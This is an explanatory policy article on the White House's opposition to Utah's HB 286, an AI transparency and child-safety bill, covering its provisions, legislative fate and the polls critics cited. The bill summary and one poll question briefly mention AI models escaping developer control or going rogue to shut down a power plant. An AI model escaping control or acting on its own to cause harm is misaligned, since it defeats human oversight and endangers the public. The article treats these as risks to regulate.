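# Political risks for the White House of fighting Utah's child-safety AI bill, HB 286

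## The bill and the White House memo

HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, was a bill before the Utah legislature in early 2026. It would have required the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and for protecting children who talk to their chatbots. Its sponsor was a Republican, and Republicans control the legislature. On 12 February 2026, the White House of President Donald Trump, also a Republican, sent Utah's legislative leaders a one-sentence memo opposing the bill. The session ended three weeks later without either chamber holding a final vote on it. Critics soon argued that the White House had taken a political risk by opposing a child-safety measure that Trump's voters were likely to favor. Whether this opposition hurt the White House politically depends partly on what the bill contained and how much the memo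 contributed to its failure.

Doug Fiefia, the sponsor, represents Herriman, Riverton and South Jordan, suburbs south-west of Salt Lake City. TechBuzz News (2026) describes him as a first-generation American who has worked in technology, including at Google. As a freshman legislator in 2025 he passed the Digital Choice Act, an online privacy law, and KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026) calls him the legislature's most ardent advocate of holding large technology companies to account. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) traces HB 286 to the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. His family is suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged him. Fiefia told the House that OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT out to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. That accusation explains much of the bill's design,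 which was meant to hold companies to their own safety promises.

### What HB 286 required

The version of the bill that went to the House floor, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defined a "frontier developer" as anyone who had used at least 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps) to train a general-purpose AI model, counting both the original training run and later adjustments. Most duties applied only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally large model did not have to give the state any plans, but it could not mislead the public about the risks or punish employees who reported them.

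The bill required each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan for "catastrophic risks". These were foreseeable ways a model might contribute to a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The model could do so by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The company had to explain in the plan how it decided that a model was capable enough to be dangerous, what safeguards it then applied, how it used outside evaluators, and how it protected its unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft.

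The bill also required a second document, the child protection plan, from large developers that ran a chatbot with at least one million monthly users, if minors were likely to use it. It defined a child safety risk as a foreseeable risk that the chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, the company had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

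The bill also required large developers to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. If a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they had 24 hours to tell a law enforcement or public safety agency. They had to give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and an employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company in the bill's top tier, the maximum first penalty was 0.2% of annual revenue.

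The bill did not say how safe a model had to be. Companies chose their own thresholds and safeguards, and the state could penalize them for failing to keep to what they had published. Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that Fiefia told a House committee, "Just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe." Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate and sponsor of most of the state's earlier AI laws, thought HB 286 went beyond that and regulated the development of the underlying models. He wanted Utah to regulate only particular uses of AI. The text mostly supports Fiefia's description, since it prescribed no design. But a plan had to cover safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance, so a company that did none of these things could hardly have complied without changing how it worked.

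Much of this came from California's SB 53, a 2025 law with the same $500 million threshold and incident-reporting deadlines. New York's RAISE Act also follows SB 53 closely. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a commentary hostile to the White House position, identifies child safety as the main addition, along with broader whistleblower protection. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning group in Utah, told the Deseret News that the additions would be very difficult to comply with.

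### Preemption and the December executive order

The White House opposed Utah's bill as part of a larger campaign for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and in 2025 the White House and its congressional allies tried and failed to pass one that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Trump then turned to an executive order, which instructs federal agencies but does not by itself override state law.

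Trump signed the executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Two of the order's instructions came close to the subject of HB 286. Trump told the commerce secretary to look for laws that forced AI developers to disclose information in ways that violated the Constitution, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state rules.

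The order also contained an exception for child safety, but it covered only one provision. Trump instructed two of his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except for otherwise lawful ones on child safety. The task force, the commerce secretary's list and the funding conditions had no such exception, as the National Education Policy Center, a research center at the University of Colorado, pointed out in a commentary. HB 286 would also have been an awkward fit for the exception, because half of it dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

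David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto (the "AI czar" in the press), had made a broader promise. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*, he said at the signing that the administration would push back on the most onerous state rules but that "kids safety, we're going to protect". Anyone who had heard that remark without reading the order could reasonably have expected the White House not to oppose a bill with a child protection plan.

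Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports that Sacks championed the order, after months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The order gave the holder of Sacks's post a say in the lawsuits, the list of onerous laws and the review of federal grants, and made him joint author of the proposal to Congress. Sacks's main argument was that 50 different sets of state rules would create a "patchwork" too confusing for companies, especially start-ups. His role in the Utah intervention is less certain. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* says only that it was "thought to be spearheaded by" him, and his name is not on the memo. He left the post in late March 2026, when his permitted 130 days of service ran out, and became co-chair of the president's council of science and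 technology advisers (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026).

### From introduction to the end of the session

Fiefia unveiled HB 286 on 19 January 2026, the day before the session opened. Cullimore had doubts from the start, telling reporters that the bill could "conflict with the intent of the executive order" and needed work, though he did not rule it out.

On 27 January the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee approved HB 286 8–0, with two members absent. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list Fiefia among the eight who voted for it. He presented the bill with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and with Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Parents' and child-safety groups spoke for the bill. The Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, and TechNet,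 a trade association of technology companies, spoke against it.

The bill came up on the House floor on 5 February and went no further. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader of the House, moved to "circle" it, or set it aside for members to return to later. The Deseret News reported that House leaders had called off the vote because of unresolved questions. The motion came a week before the White House memo, although UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* puts the memo a few days before the motion. The legislature's action history, which appears on a bill-tracking page, PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), dates the circling to 5 February. Another tracking page, WritingPartners' *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), is stamped 10 February and already lists the bill as circled.

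White House officials were probably already talking to Fiefia in private by then. Axios' *Scoop*, the report that made the dispute public on 15 February, cited a single anonymous source who described several conversations over the previous two weeks in which officials urged Fiefia not to move the bill forward. According to the source, they offered no changes that would make it acceptable, and one official said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him. Fiefia has confirmed the contacts in milder terms, saying that he engaged with the White House at every stage of the bill. If the source's timing is right, the conversations began within days of the circling and may have contributed to it, although the leaders cited only the unresolved questions.

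The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated Thursday 12 February, is a one-sentence memo from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with state and local governments. The office declared itself "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". It gave no legal argument and did not identify the clauses it objected to. The memo has no addressee; Axios reported that it went to Cullimore, and the Deseret News that it went to legislative leaders. Some later accounts, including the law firm Mintz's newsletter *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), date the memo to 15 February, but that is the day Axios published its story.

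The memo went beyond the procedures in Trump's order, which dealt with laws that states had already passed. In March an unnamed White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). The official did not comment on the memo.

Utah's leaders did not defend the bill. Michael McKell, its Republican sponsor in the Senate, called the White House's engagement "refreshing" and spoke of possibly walking away from HB 286. He said the administration had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when KUER asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand objections to a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". Little in the bill's text supports that complaint. HB 286 excluded lawful federal activity from its definition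 of catastrophic risk and let companies redact anything in their published documents that national security required them to withhold.

Governor Spencer Cox and Republican legislators from 22 states protested the federal pressure, but HB 286 did not advance. On 3 March the House moved it from the floor calendar to the Rules Committee. On 6 March, the last day of the session, the House struck the bill's enacting clause, which gives a bill legal force, and filed it among the bills that had not passed.

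Accounts that say HB 286 died in the Senate are therefore wrong. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) does not show the bill reaching the Senate, and the tracker of the Better Utah Institute, a local advocacy group, leaves every Senate stage blank. The mistake may come from confusing the bill with HB 438, Fiefia's other AI bill of the session, which would have set rules for companion chatbots and required them to remind minors hourly that they were not talking to a human. The House passed that bill 68–1 on 20 February. It failed in the Senate 12–15 on 5 March, according to PRIA (2026).

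Supporters of HB 286 blamed the White House for its defeat. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). The bill had already stalled when the memo arrived, and Cullimore had objected even earlier. But a circled bill can still get a vote. The Senate circled HB 438 on 4 March and voted on it the next day. The House had three weeks after the memo to bring HB 286 back. Schultz promised to keep studying HB 286 but told reporters that HB 438 was the bill that would go forward "for sure". The memo most likely turned a delay into a defeat, though the bill might have failed without it.

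## The argument that opposing the bill would backfire, and the replies

Veronica Irwin described the political risk in the newsletter Transformer on 20 February 2026, eight days after the White House memo. Irwin found the intervention surprising because the bill was fairly light-touch, its sponsor was a Republican in a deep-red state, and its supporters had pitched it as a child-safety measure, a cause that Trump's base "reliably rallies around". Irwin wrote only that there was "a risk" that the intervention "sparks a backlash", and did not say who would react, when, or what the White House would lose. As evidence, Irwin cited a rebuke from Governor Cox and a poll in which most Utah voters worried that the state would regulate AI too little. The Secure AI Project had commissioned that poll, and its representative had presented HB 286 to the House committee alongside Fiefia.

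Irwin also quoted Michael Toscano, who directs a technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that favors AI regulation. Toscano said the White House "took something that was potentially negotiable and turned it into something existential". Presumably he meant that calling the bill "unfixable" left nothing to negotiate. Utah's legislators could no longer settle the dispute by amending the bill, and had to decide whether their state could regulate AI developers at all, against the opposition of a president from their own party. This helped the White House in the short run, because Utah's leaders gave way.

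Both sources had a stake in the subject. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) discloses that most of the newsletter's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and that the newsletter starts from the view that advanced AI may pose "significant societal-scale risks". It also states that funders do not choose or review stories. Toscano's organization, the Institute for Family Studies, both polls voters and campaigns. In its *Utah Poll* (2026), Toscano and Grant Bailey forecast that HB 286 "will be popular with voters" and assured Utah's lawmakers that the public supported them. They inferred the bill's popularity from questions about fining AI companies for harm.

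### Other versions of the argument

Several other writers attacked the memo over the next few weeks. Most argued that the White House was wrong, and only a few argued that it would suffer politically.

In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), published by Model Republic, Tyler Johnston accused Sacks of inconsistency. Sacks had praised New York's governor for moving her state's AI bill closer to California's, but he gave no such credit to Fiefia, who had modeled his bill on California's from the start. HB 286 even had a mechanism for aligning its incident reports with federal rules. Johnston suggested that if Sacks wanted to stop the most onerous state bills, he could have started with a Tennessee bill that would make it a felony to train an AI model to give emotional support. Johnston belongs to the Midas Project, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The group describes itself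 as a watchdog that monitors technology companies and counters "corporate propaganda".

On 25 February, the Deseret News ran a version of the argument that came closer to electoral politics. It argued that the White House had broken a promise to Trump voters by presenting the December executive order as a way to fight "woke" blue states, with child safety exempt, and then targeting Utah first. It said that loyalty to the party "should go both ways" and that Republican lawmakers who pressed on with HB 286 could be confident that voters would back them. The article reassured legislators more than it warned the White House. The Institute for Family Studies lists it on its site as *The White House is wrong* (2026), and the polling in it is the institute's. Compact, a political magazine, published a parallel article.

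In the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), Justin Haskins argued from conservative principle and made no forecast about elections. Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute and a senior fellow at Our Republic, wrote that the Tenth Amendment leaves consumer protection and child safety largely to the states, and that a White House with real objections would have proposed fixes. He also praised the bill for giving trial lawyers no private right of action, but this overlooks whistleblowers' right to sue their employers.

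Neither did Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that says it does policy advocacy in the public interest. Its statement, *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, by Chris MacKenzie, quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way".

*How The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints Found Itself* (2026), an article on Utah's technology politics, quotes an anonymous conservative business leader who supports Trump. He complained that Trump's advisers were "putting the president on the 10 percent side of a 90/10 issue". He favors some oversight of AI, so he was not a neutral judge.

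### From worried voters to a political cost

The argument depends on four claims, though none of these writers broke it into steps. The first is that most voters, including Trump's, worry about what AI does to children. The second is that these voters would see HB 286 as a bill about that. The third is that they would learn that the White House had stopped it. The fourth is that they, or Republican politicians, would care enough to act.

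Hardly anyone disputes that the public worries about children's safety. Even Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Semafor that "Kids' safety is the issue the public most cares about". The better objection is that this worry does not by itself show that voters wanted HB 286, because worried parents may not want a state law. Derek Monson, in *Guest opinion*, wrote that Utahns want the law to respect parents' responsibility for their children and do not want legislators to slow the development of useful AI. Monson heads the Sutherland Institute, a Utah policy group whose own survey found that most voters in the state thought monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job. Jennie DeSerio, who blames TikTok's algorithm for her son's suicide and lobbied for HB 286, answered that no parent can "outsmart an algorithm" (Deseret News, 2026). The two views are compatible,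 since a parent can accept the main responsibility and still want companies to disclose what they know about the risks. Most voters in the Sutherland survey also wanted some regulation of AI businesses.

It is less clear that voters would see HB 286 as a child-safety bill. In AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), Republican state senator Dan McCay objected that the bill covered much more than children, since it also protected whistleblowers and made AI companies publish the dangers they foresaw. He said it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". He added that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet had not ruined society, and that he distrusted anyone who tried to scare people into regulation. House Speaker Mike Schultz likewise told the Deseret News that HB 286 "went well beyond protecting kids".

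McCay had a personal interest, since Fiefia was running against him for his Senate seat. But he was right about the bill's scope, because its rules on catastrophic risks would have applied even to a large developer with no chatbot for children. His claim about driving companies out of Utah is weaker, because the bill exempted start-ups from most of its duties.

But voters rarely read bills, and both sides talked about this one in terms of children. Fiefia told the House about Adam Raine. On the day of the memo, the Deseret News (2026) published an op-ed against HB 286 that also appealed to children's welfare. It argued that companies would have to publish the risks they foresaw, that activists would use those reports against them, and that the companies might then slow work on AI that helps children with dyslexia or prosthetic limbs. That argument accepts that voters will judge the bill by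 what it does for children. McCay's point gave legislators a respectable reason to vote no, but it was unlikely to reassure worried parents, who might not like the bill any less on learning that it also protected whistleblowers.

In reply, a White House official told Axios in February that the administration "fully supports child safety". If so, its objection must have been to the rest of the bill, and officials could have offered to accept the child protection plan if Fiefia dropped everything else. That would have deprived critics of their best argument. Axios's source said officials offered no changes. Utah's leaders were in a better position because they could point worried parents to HB 438, Fiefia's narrower chatbot bill, until the Senate voted it down too.

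The argument is weakest on whether voters would hear about the White House's opposition. The White House had addressed legislators, not the public, about a bill that had already stalled. The bill's supporters tried to publicize the memo. Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) describes two digital billboard designs that rotated among four sites in downtown Salt Lake City for a week. The Child First Policy Center, an advocacy group, paid "a few thousand dollars" for them. The billboards could reach legislators and reporters, but not many voters outside the city.

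The billboards also named Sacks and not Trump, as did nearly everyone else. Fiefia complained of "an unelected federal bureaucrat", and the center's policy director, Melissa McKay, of "an unelected Silicon Valley adviser". This was prudent in a Republican state, because Trump voters could resent the memo without turning against him, but it also made the memo less likely to hurt the president politically. After Sacks left his post in March, people who blamed him personally had less to be angry about.

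News coverage spread the story further. NPR and AP both covered it for national audiences, and KSL's headline began "Utah built a shield against AI harm" and continued "the White House knocked it down". A candidate or super PAC with enough money could also revive the episode in October for voters who missed it in February. Whether the public learned of the memo would therefore depend largely on who chose to advertise it.

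Even voters who knew about the White House's opposition and disapproved of it might not change their vote. People can hold a firm opinion on an issue but give it little weight when voting, which political scientists call low salience. In April, AP's reporter watched Fiefia meet a dozen Republican activists on a back deck in Riverton, where they discussed water supplies, fraud by illegal immigrants and chemtrails (a conspiracy theory about aircraft). Fiefia wanted to start with AI and admitted that it sounded like "this is all you talk about". One guest, a structural engineer, was unsure whether to be scared of AI. Asked about defying the administration, Fiefia said that he agreed with much of what Trump says on taxes and disagreed with him on this. His voters could likewise disagree with Trump on this issue while agreeing with him on others.

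A backlash among officials could happen without much public attention. Legislators, donors and activists follow such quarrels closely, and a few of them can block a bill in Congress or fund a challenger. Toscano's remark about an "existential" choice applies most directly to legislators, because those who might have settled for a weaker bill had to take sides. They also had more to lose than voters did, because the December order threatened lawsuits and the loss of broadband money.

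Utah is an unusual place to look for either kind of reaction. Many Latter-day Saint voters distrusted Trump in 2016, when an independent candidate, Evan McMullin, helped keep him below half the state's vote. Utah Republicans have since been freer than most to disagree with him, so open criticism from them is weaker evidence of a national problem than the same criticism from Republicans in Florida or Texas.

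### Why the White House might have accepted the risk

Sacks does not appear to have commented publicly on HB 286, but his earlier statements partly explain the memo. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) quotes his usual complaint that small companies are burdened by "50 different states running in 50 different directions". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Sacks said on a podcast that California's SB 53 was not bad by itself and that the trouble came from each state having its own law. By that reasoning, even a harmless Utah bill does damage by adding another set of rules. That would explain why officials offered Fiefia no amendments, since no change to the text could have met the objection.

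HB 286 was still a poor example of the problem, because it closely followed California's law and required little of small companies. Its additions created some of the variation that Sacks complained about. A large developer would have had to write one more plan and check one more set of definitions, which is inconvenient but well short of states moving in 50 directions. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, argued more generally in March that "one national framework" would give innovators certainty that only Congress could provide. NPR paired his remarks to reporters with a response from Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, who also dislikes patchworks but wants states to keep their powers until a strong federal law exists.

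The administration's other main argument was competition with China. Asked about Utah, White House spokesperson Liz Huston said Trump's policy was to sustain American dominance in AI for the sake of national security and the economy. Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, warned that a patchwork of state rules could endanger national security in a global AI race, the Deseret News (2026) reported. This argument suits HB 286 better than the one about start-ups, because the bill covered the companies that compete with China's best. But California already required those companies to publish plans for catastrophic risks, so Utah's version would have slowed them little. Haskins made the opposite case in the Washington Examiner. He wrote that the European Union and China already regulate AI and that multinational companies often follow the strictest rules they face, so Americans may end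 up living under foreign rules if they write none of their own.

The White House may have had a less public motive that mattered more, which was that a mild bill in a red state threatened it more than a harsh one in a blue state. Sacks had presented preemption as a defense against Democrats, and The Blaze, a conservative outlet, quoted him as wanting to stop "blue states trying to insert their woke ideology in AI models". He could not have described a Utah law that way. Axios noted then that California's law and a Republican copy of it might together set a de facto national standard just as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption. Medlir Mema, who runs Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint group concerned with AI, thought this was the whole reason for the memo. Mema said that if Utah could make AI companies accountable, the federal government would have no excuse for not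 doing the same.

Utah would also have been a good place to make an example of a legislator. Toscano told Transformer that the strategy was "to make it as painful as possible" for Republican legislators to pass anything. Irwin's article contained both the warning of a backlash and the best explanation of why the White House might risk one. A quarrel with one legislator in a safe state is a minor problem for the White House if it persuades others not to try.

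There is some evidence that states were deterred. Axios reported in March that fear of angering the White House was discouraging AI bills in several red states, and AP wrote in April that bills in Louisiana and Missouri had stalled because of the administration's resistance. Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* reports that Democrats in Virginia shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills, partly for fear of losing federal broadband money. Little of this shows that the Utah memo itself deterred states. The broadband threat came from the December order, and Daniel Perez, the speaker of Florida's House, blocked Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill while saying he shared the White House's view. By June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) was reporting that states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite the president's warning.

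Deterrence would in any case only have delayed legislation. Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year, so defeating HB 286 in March put off a similar law until at least the following winter. That delay was much more useful if Congress passed a national standard in the meantime. Irwin estimated in February that Congress had about four months before the midterm campaign took over, and saw little sign of progress.

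### Four possible costs

Opposing the bill could have backfired in at least four ways, any of which could have happened without the others. The White House could have lost votes, provoked open dissent among Republicans, made federal preemption harder to achieve, or strengthened Fiefia's position.

Lost votes are the hardest effect to trace to the memo. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Republican losses in November wouldn't by themselves show that the memo hurt the party. Better evidence would be voters saying they stopped supporting a Republican because of AI or child safety, or Republican candidates doing worse in districts where opponents ran ads on the subject than in similar districts without such ads. If people who disliked the White House's AI policy voted Republican at the usual rate, that would be evidence that the policy didn't lose the party votes.

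Dissent is easier to observe, but it has to be compared with what came before. Some Republicans had already fought the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and if they objected again, that would show only that the memo had not changed their minds. It would be stronger evidence of a backfire if Republicans who had supported the administration's AI policy, or kept quiet about it, broke with it after February. Votes and signed letters should count for more than anonymous complaints. If legislators dropped their own bills, or leaders adopted the White House's arguments as Utah's did, that would be evidence that the pressure had worked.

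A failure to pass preemption would also not be enough to show that opposing HB 286 backfired, because Congress had turned preemption down twice before the memo existed. The Utah fight would have to have made preemption harder to pass. Members of Congress might cite the memo as a reason to doubt White House promises on child safety, or the White House might have to protect more state laws in a federal bill than it had offered to protect in December. If a preemption law passed on the administration's original terms, that would be strong evidence that the Utah fight had not hurt its push for preemption.

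The Republican primary on 23 June was an unusually direct test of Fiefia's position, because his opponent, McCay, had publicly said that the death of HB 286 was a good thing. A defeat for Fiefia would suggest that Republican voters did not mind the memo, or even agreed with it. A victory would be harder to interpret, since challengers also win because of local grievances, better organization or a weak incumbent. It would count as political damage from the memo only if the dispute had brought Fiefia voters, money or attention he would otherwise have lacked.

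## What the polls cited in February measured

Critics of the White House memo relied on three surveys, all finished before the memo existed. The Institute for Family Studies ran a national poll in September 2025 and a larger one that December, with extra interviews in Utah. Two advocacy groups that supported HB 286 paid for the third, a poll of Utah voters in January 2026. The surveys measured what people already thought about AI and children, so they could not show how voters reacted to the memo. The answers also depended a good deal on how the pollsters worded the questions.

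### A choice between children and preemption

The most quoted result is that 89% of Trump voters and 95% of those who backed Kamala Harris in 2024 want Congress to put child safety before the growth of the tech industry. It comes from the September poll, which the institute published as *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*. The institute and the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 Americans of voting age whether Congress should give higher priority to "preventing states from passing their own AI laws" that could burden tech companies and slow the industry's growth, or to setting "guardrails to protect children" against the dangers of AI, including suicide, sexual exploitation and addiction. The two options appeared in random order to avoid favoring whichever came first.

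Respondents were choosing between child safety and preemption, not between child safety and industry growth, as Transformer summarized it. That makes the poll more relevant to Utah than the summary suggests, because the White House was trying to stop a state from passing its own AI law. But the two answers are compatible. Congress could protect children and also overrule the states, and Trump's December order proposed something close to that, preemption with an exception for child-safety laws. A voter who liked that plan could still have put child safety first, so the institute went too far when it concluded that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states".

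The wording also made it much harder to choose the answer favoring preemption, because it set suicide and sexual exploitation against a benefit that went only to companies. A supporter of preemption would have left out the suicides and mentioned competition with China or start-ups struggling with 50 sets of rules.

The institute had asked about preemption alone three months earlier, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. In *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), it reported that 55% of voters opposed the ban, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. Among Trump voters, 44% were opposed, 23% in favor and 33% unsure. So about twice as many Trump voters chose children over preemption in September as had opposed preemption in June. Some may have changed their minds over the summer, but the difference between the questions probably explains most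 of the gap. Only two of the 2,000 people in the September poll answered "I don't know", compared with more than a quarter who were unsure in June. The 89% figure therefore exaggerates Trump voters' opposition to preemption, though those who had an opinion in June did oppose the ban by nearly two to one.

Three other questions in the September poll are better evidence that parents' fears cross party lines, though they concerned measures that HB 286 would not have enacted. Among Trump voters, 96% wanted to prohibit companies from offering minors chatbots that engage in sexual conversations, 88% wanted families to be able to sue over harm to a child, and 92% wanted AI companies to have a legal duty to act in their users' interests.

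### The December survey and its Utah sample

The institute's second survey reached almost 6,200 people through a different polling company. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a national sample and oversamples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. An oversample is a set of extra interviews in one place, done so that a pollster can report its answers separately. The Utah sample had more than 500 voters.

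In Utah, 70% of voters polled took a negative view of AI's effect on society. That total combines the 31% who called AI "a big threat" with the 39% who called it "concerning". The only other choices were "intriguing" and "exciting", so voters with mixed feelings had to choose a positive or negative answer, and "concerning" is mild enough that even an enthusiast might choose it.

Two other Utah polls found calmer views of AI. The Sutherland Institute, the Utah policy group whose director argued that parents should take the lead, surveyed 1,147 voters with the firm Y2 Analytics between 27 January and 9 February, while the House was considering HB 286. Monson (2026), in *Utah & AI*, reports that when voters said in their own words what AI brought to mind, neutral answers were the most common, followed by negative ones. In May, Morning Consult polled 802 registered voters for the Deseret News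 (2026) and the University of Utah's Hinckley Institute of Politics, and found feelings about AI fairly evenly split. National opinion of AI was worsening over those months, so the difference from the December result more likely comes from the answer choices offered than from a change in Utahns' views.

The December survey also found that 63% of Utah's Republicans and 68% of its Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies treated this as support for bills like HB 286. But according to Toscano and Stone, the question was about states' freedom to regulate "the use of AI in businesses and at home". That is closer to the rules on particular uses that Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, preferred to HB 286. Most respondents may never have thought about the difference between using AI and developing it, but the result doesn't show that they rejected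 his view.

The institute based its forecast that HB 286 would be popular on a set of questions about fines. Respondents said whether an AI company should face major penalties in each of five situations. Nationally, 70% said yes if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support fell to 58% for a serious error in a legal case and 43% for giving a student bad study help. Most Utah voters supported fines in the first four situations. According to the institute's op-ed in the Deseret News, more than 70% of Utah voters wanted companies held seriously liable for major damage to infrastructure or serious harm to people.

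These situations resemble the harms that HB 286 covered, and the drop to 43% suggests that people were not approving every punishment proposed. But the questions were about punishing a company after a disaster, whereas HB 286 would have penalized a company for failing to publish a plan or follow it, even if nobody had been hurt. A conservative who dislikes regulation might prefer to let companies do as they please and make them pay for any damage.

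Toscano and Stone say they worded the survey as neutrally as they could, and cite respondents who complained that it was biased in favor of AI. Such complaints prove little, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to leave comments, and Toscano and Stone did not formally count them. Some of the results are more persuasive, because a survey rigged against the White House would probably have produced worse numbers for its AI adviser, David Sacks. Respondents saw a statement by Sacks, without his name, that America should help its AI companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". Nationally, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Even in Utah, 30% agreed and 29% disagreed.

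The December survey also found that many people had no settled view about children and chatbots. Only 8% thought chatbots can be good friends and companions for children, 48% thought they can't, and about 45% were unsure or didn't know what AI companions were. When parents picked their worries about their children's future from a list, 39% chose the way technology is changing childhood, fewer than chose health, crime or schooling. The near-unanimous results of the September poll came from questions that named the harm and gave respondents little reason to be unsure.

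### One January poll behind two Utah figures

Transformer cited a Utah poll in which 71% worried that the state would regulate AI too little. Supporters of HB 286 also claimed that 90% of Utah voters backed the bill. Both figures come from a single survey. The press release announcing the bill, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, attributes them to a "recent statewide survey". The Deseret News (2026) identifies it as a January poll by the firm Public Opinion Strategies for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, a youth advocacy group. The 71% therefore does not independently confirm the 90%, because both figures have the same sample and sponsors, and any faults in the questionnaire could affect both.

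The sponsors were not neutral about the result either. TechBuzz News reports that the Secure AI Project helped shape HB 286.

People attached the 90% figure to broader claims as it circulated. According to the text of the press release, 90% of voters (76% strongly) favored requiring AI developers to adopt "safety and security protocols" that would protect children and limit critical risks. In the release's subtitle, this became 90% support for "the bill". The Deseret News reported that more than 90% supported "every component" of HB 286. The Institute for Family Studies then said in a footnote that the firm had polled HB 286 directly.

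The Deseret News account suggests that respondents heard the bill's main parts described one at a time. Voters who like every part of a bill are unlikely to reject the whole, so the poll counts in the bill's favor. But a list of parts leaves out opponents' arguments against the bill as a whole, such as that Utah would be adding another set of rules to California's, or that the president's staff might object.

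The 71% figure needs a similar correction. These voters said they were *more* concerned that Utah would regulate AI too little, "potentially harming children and consumers". The other choice was presumably that the state would regulate too much. Voters could pick the first answer without being very worried about either outcome.

### Sampling error and one-sided wording

The margin of error measures how far chance can move a poll's result up or down because pollsters interview only a sample of the public. At the usual 95% level of confidence, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share of people giving an answer and *n* is the number interviewed. Neither the press release nor the Deseret News gave the size of the January sample, but 500 is common for a state poll and is roughly the size of the institute's Utah sample. With 500 people evenly divided, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/500),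 or about 4.4 percentage points. Pollsters usually quote the margin for an even split because it is the largest. For a result of 90%, the margin is about 2.6 points, giving a plausible range of 87% to 93%.

Real margins are somewhat wider, because pollsters give some people's answers more weight to make the sample match the population. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for example, reports a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, where the formula gives 3.1. Sampling error still could not make an evenly divided state look 90% in favor, but it could easily produce a small difference between groups. If 100 of the institute's 500 Utah voters were Democrats, their 68% support for state regulation would have a margin of about 9 points, so the five-point gap between them and Republicans may be due to chance.

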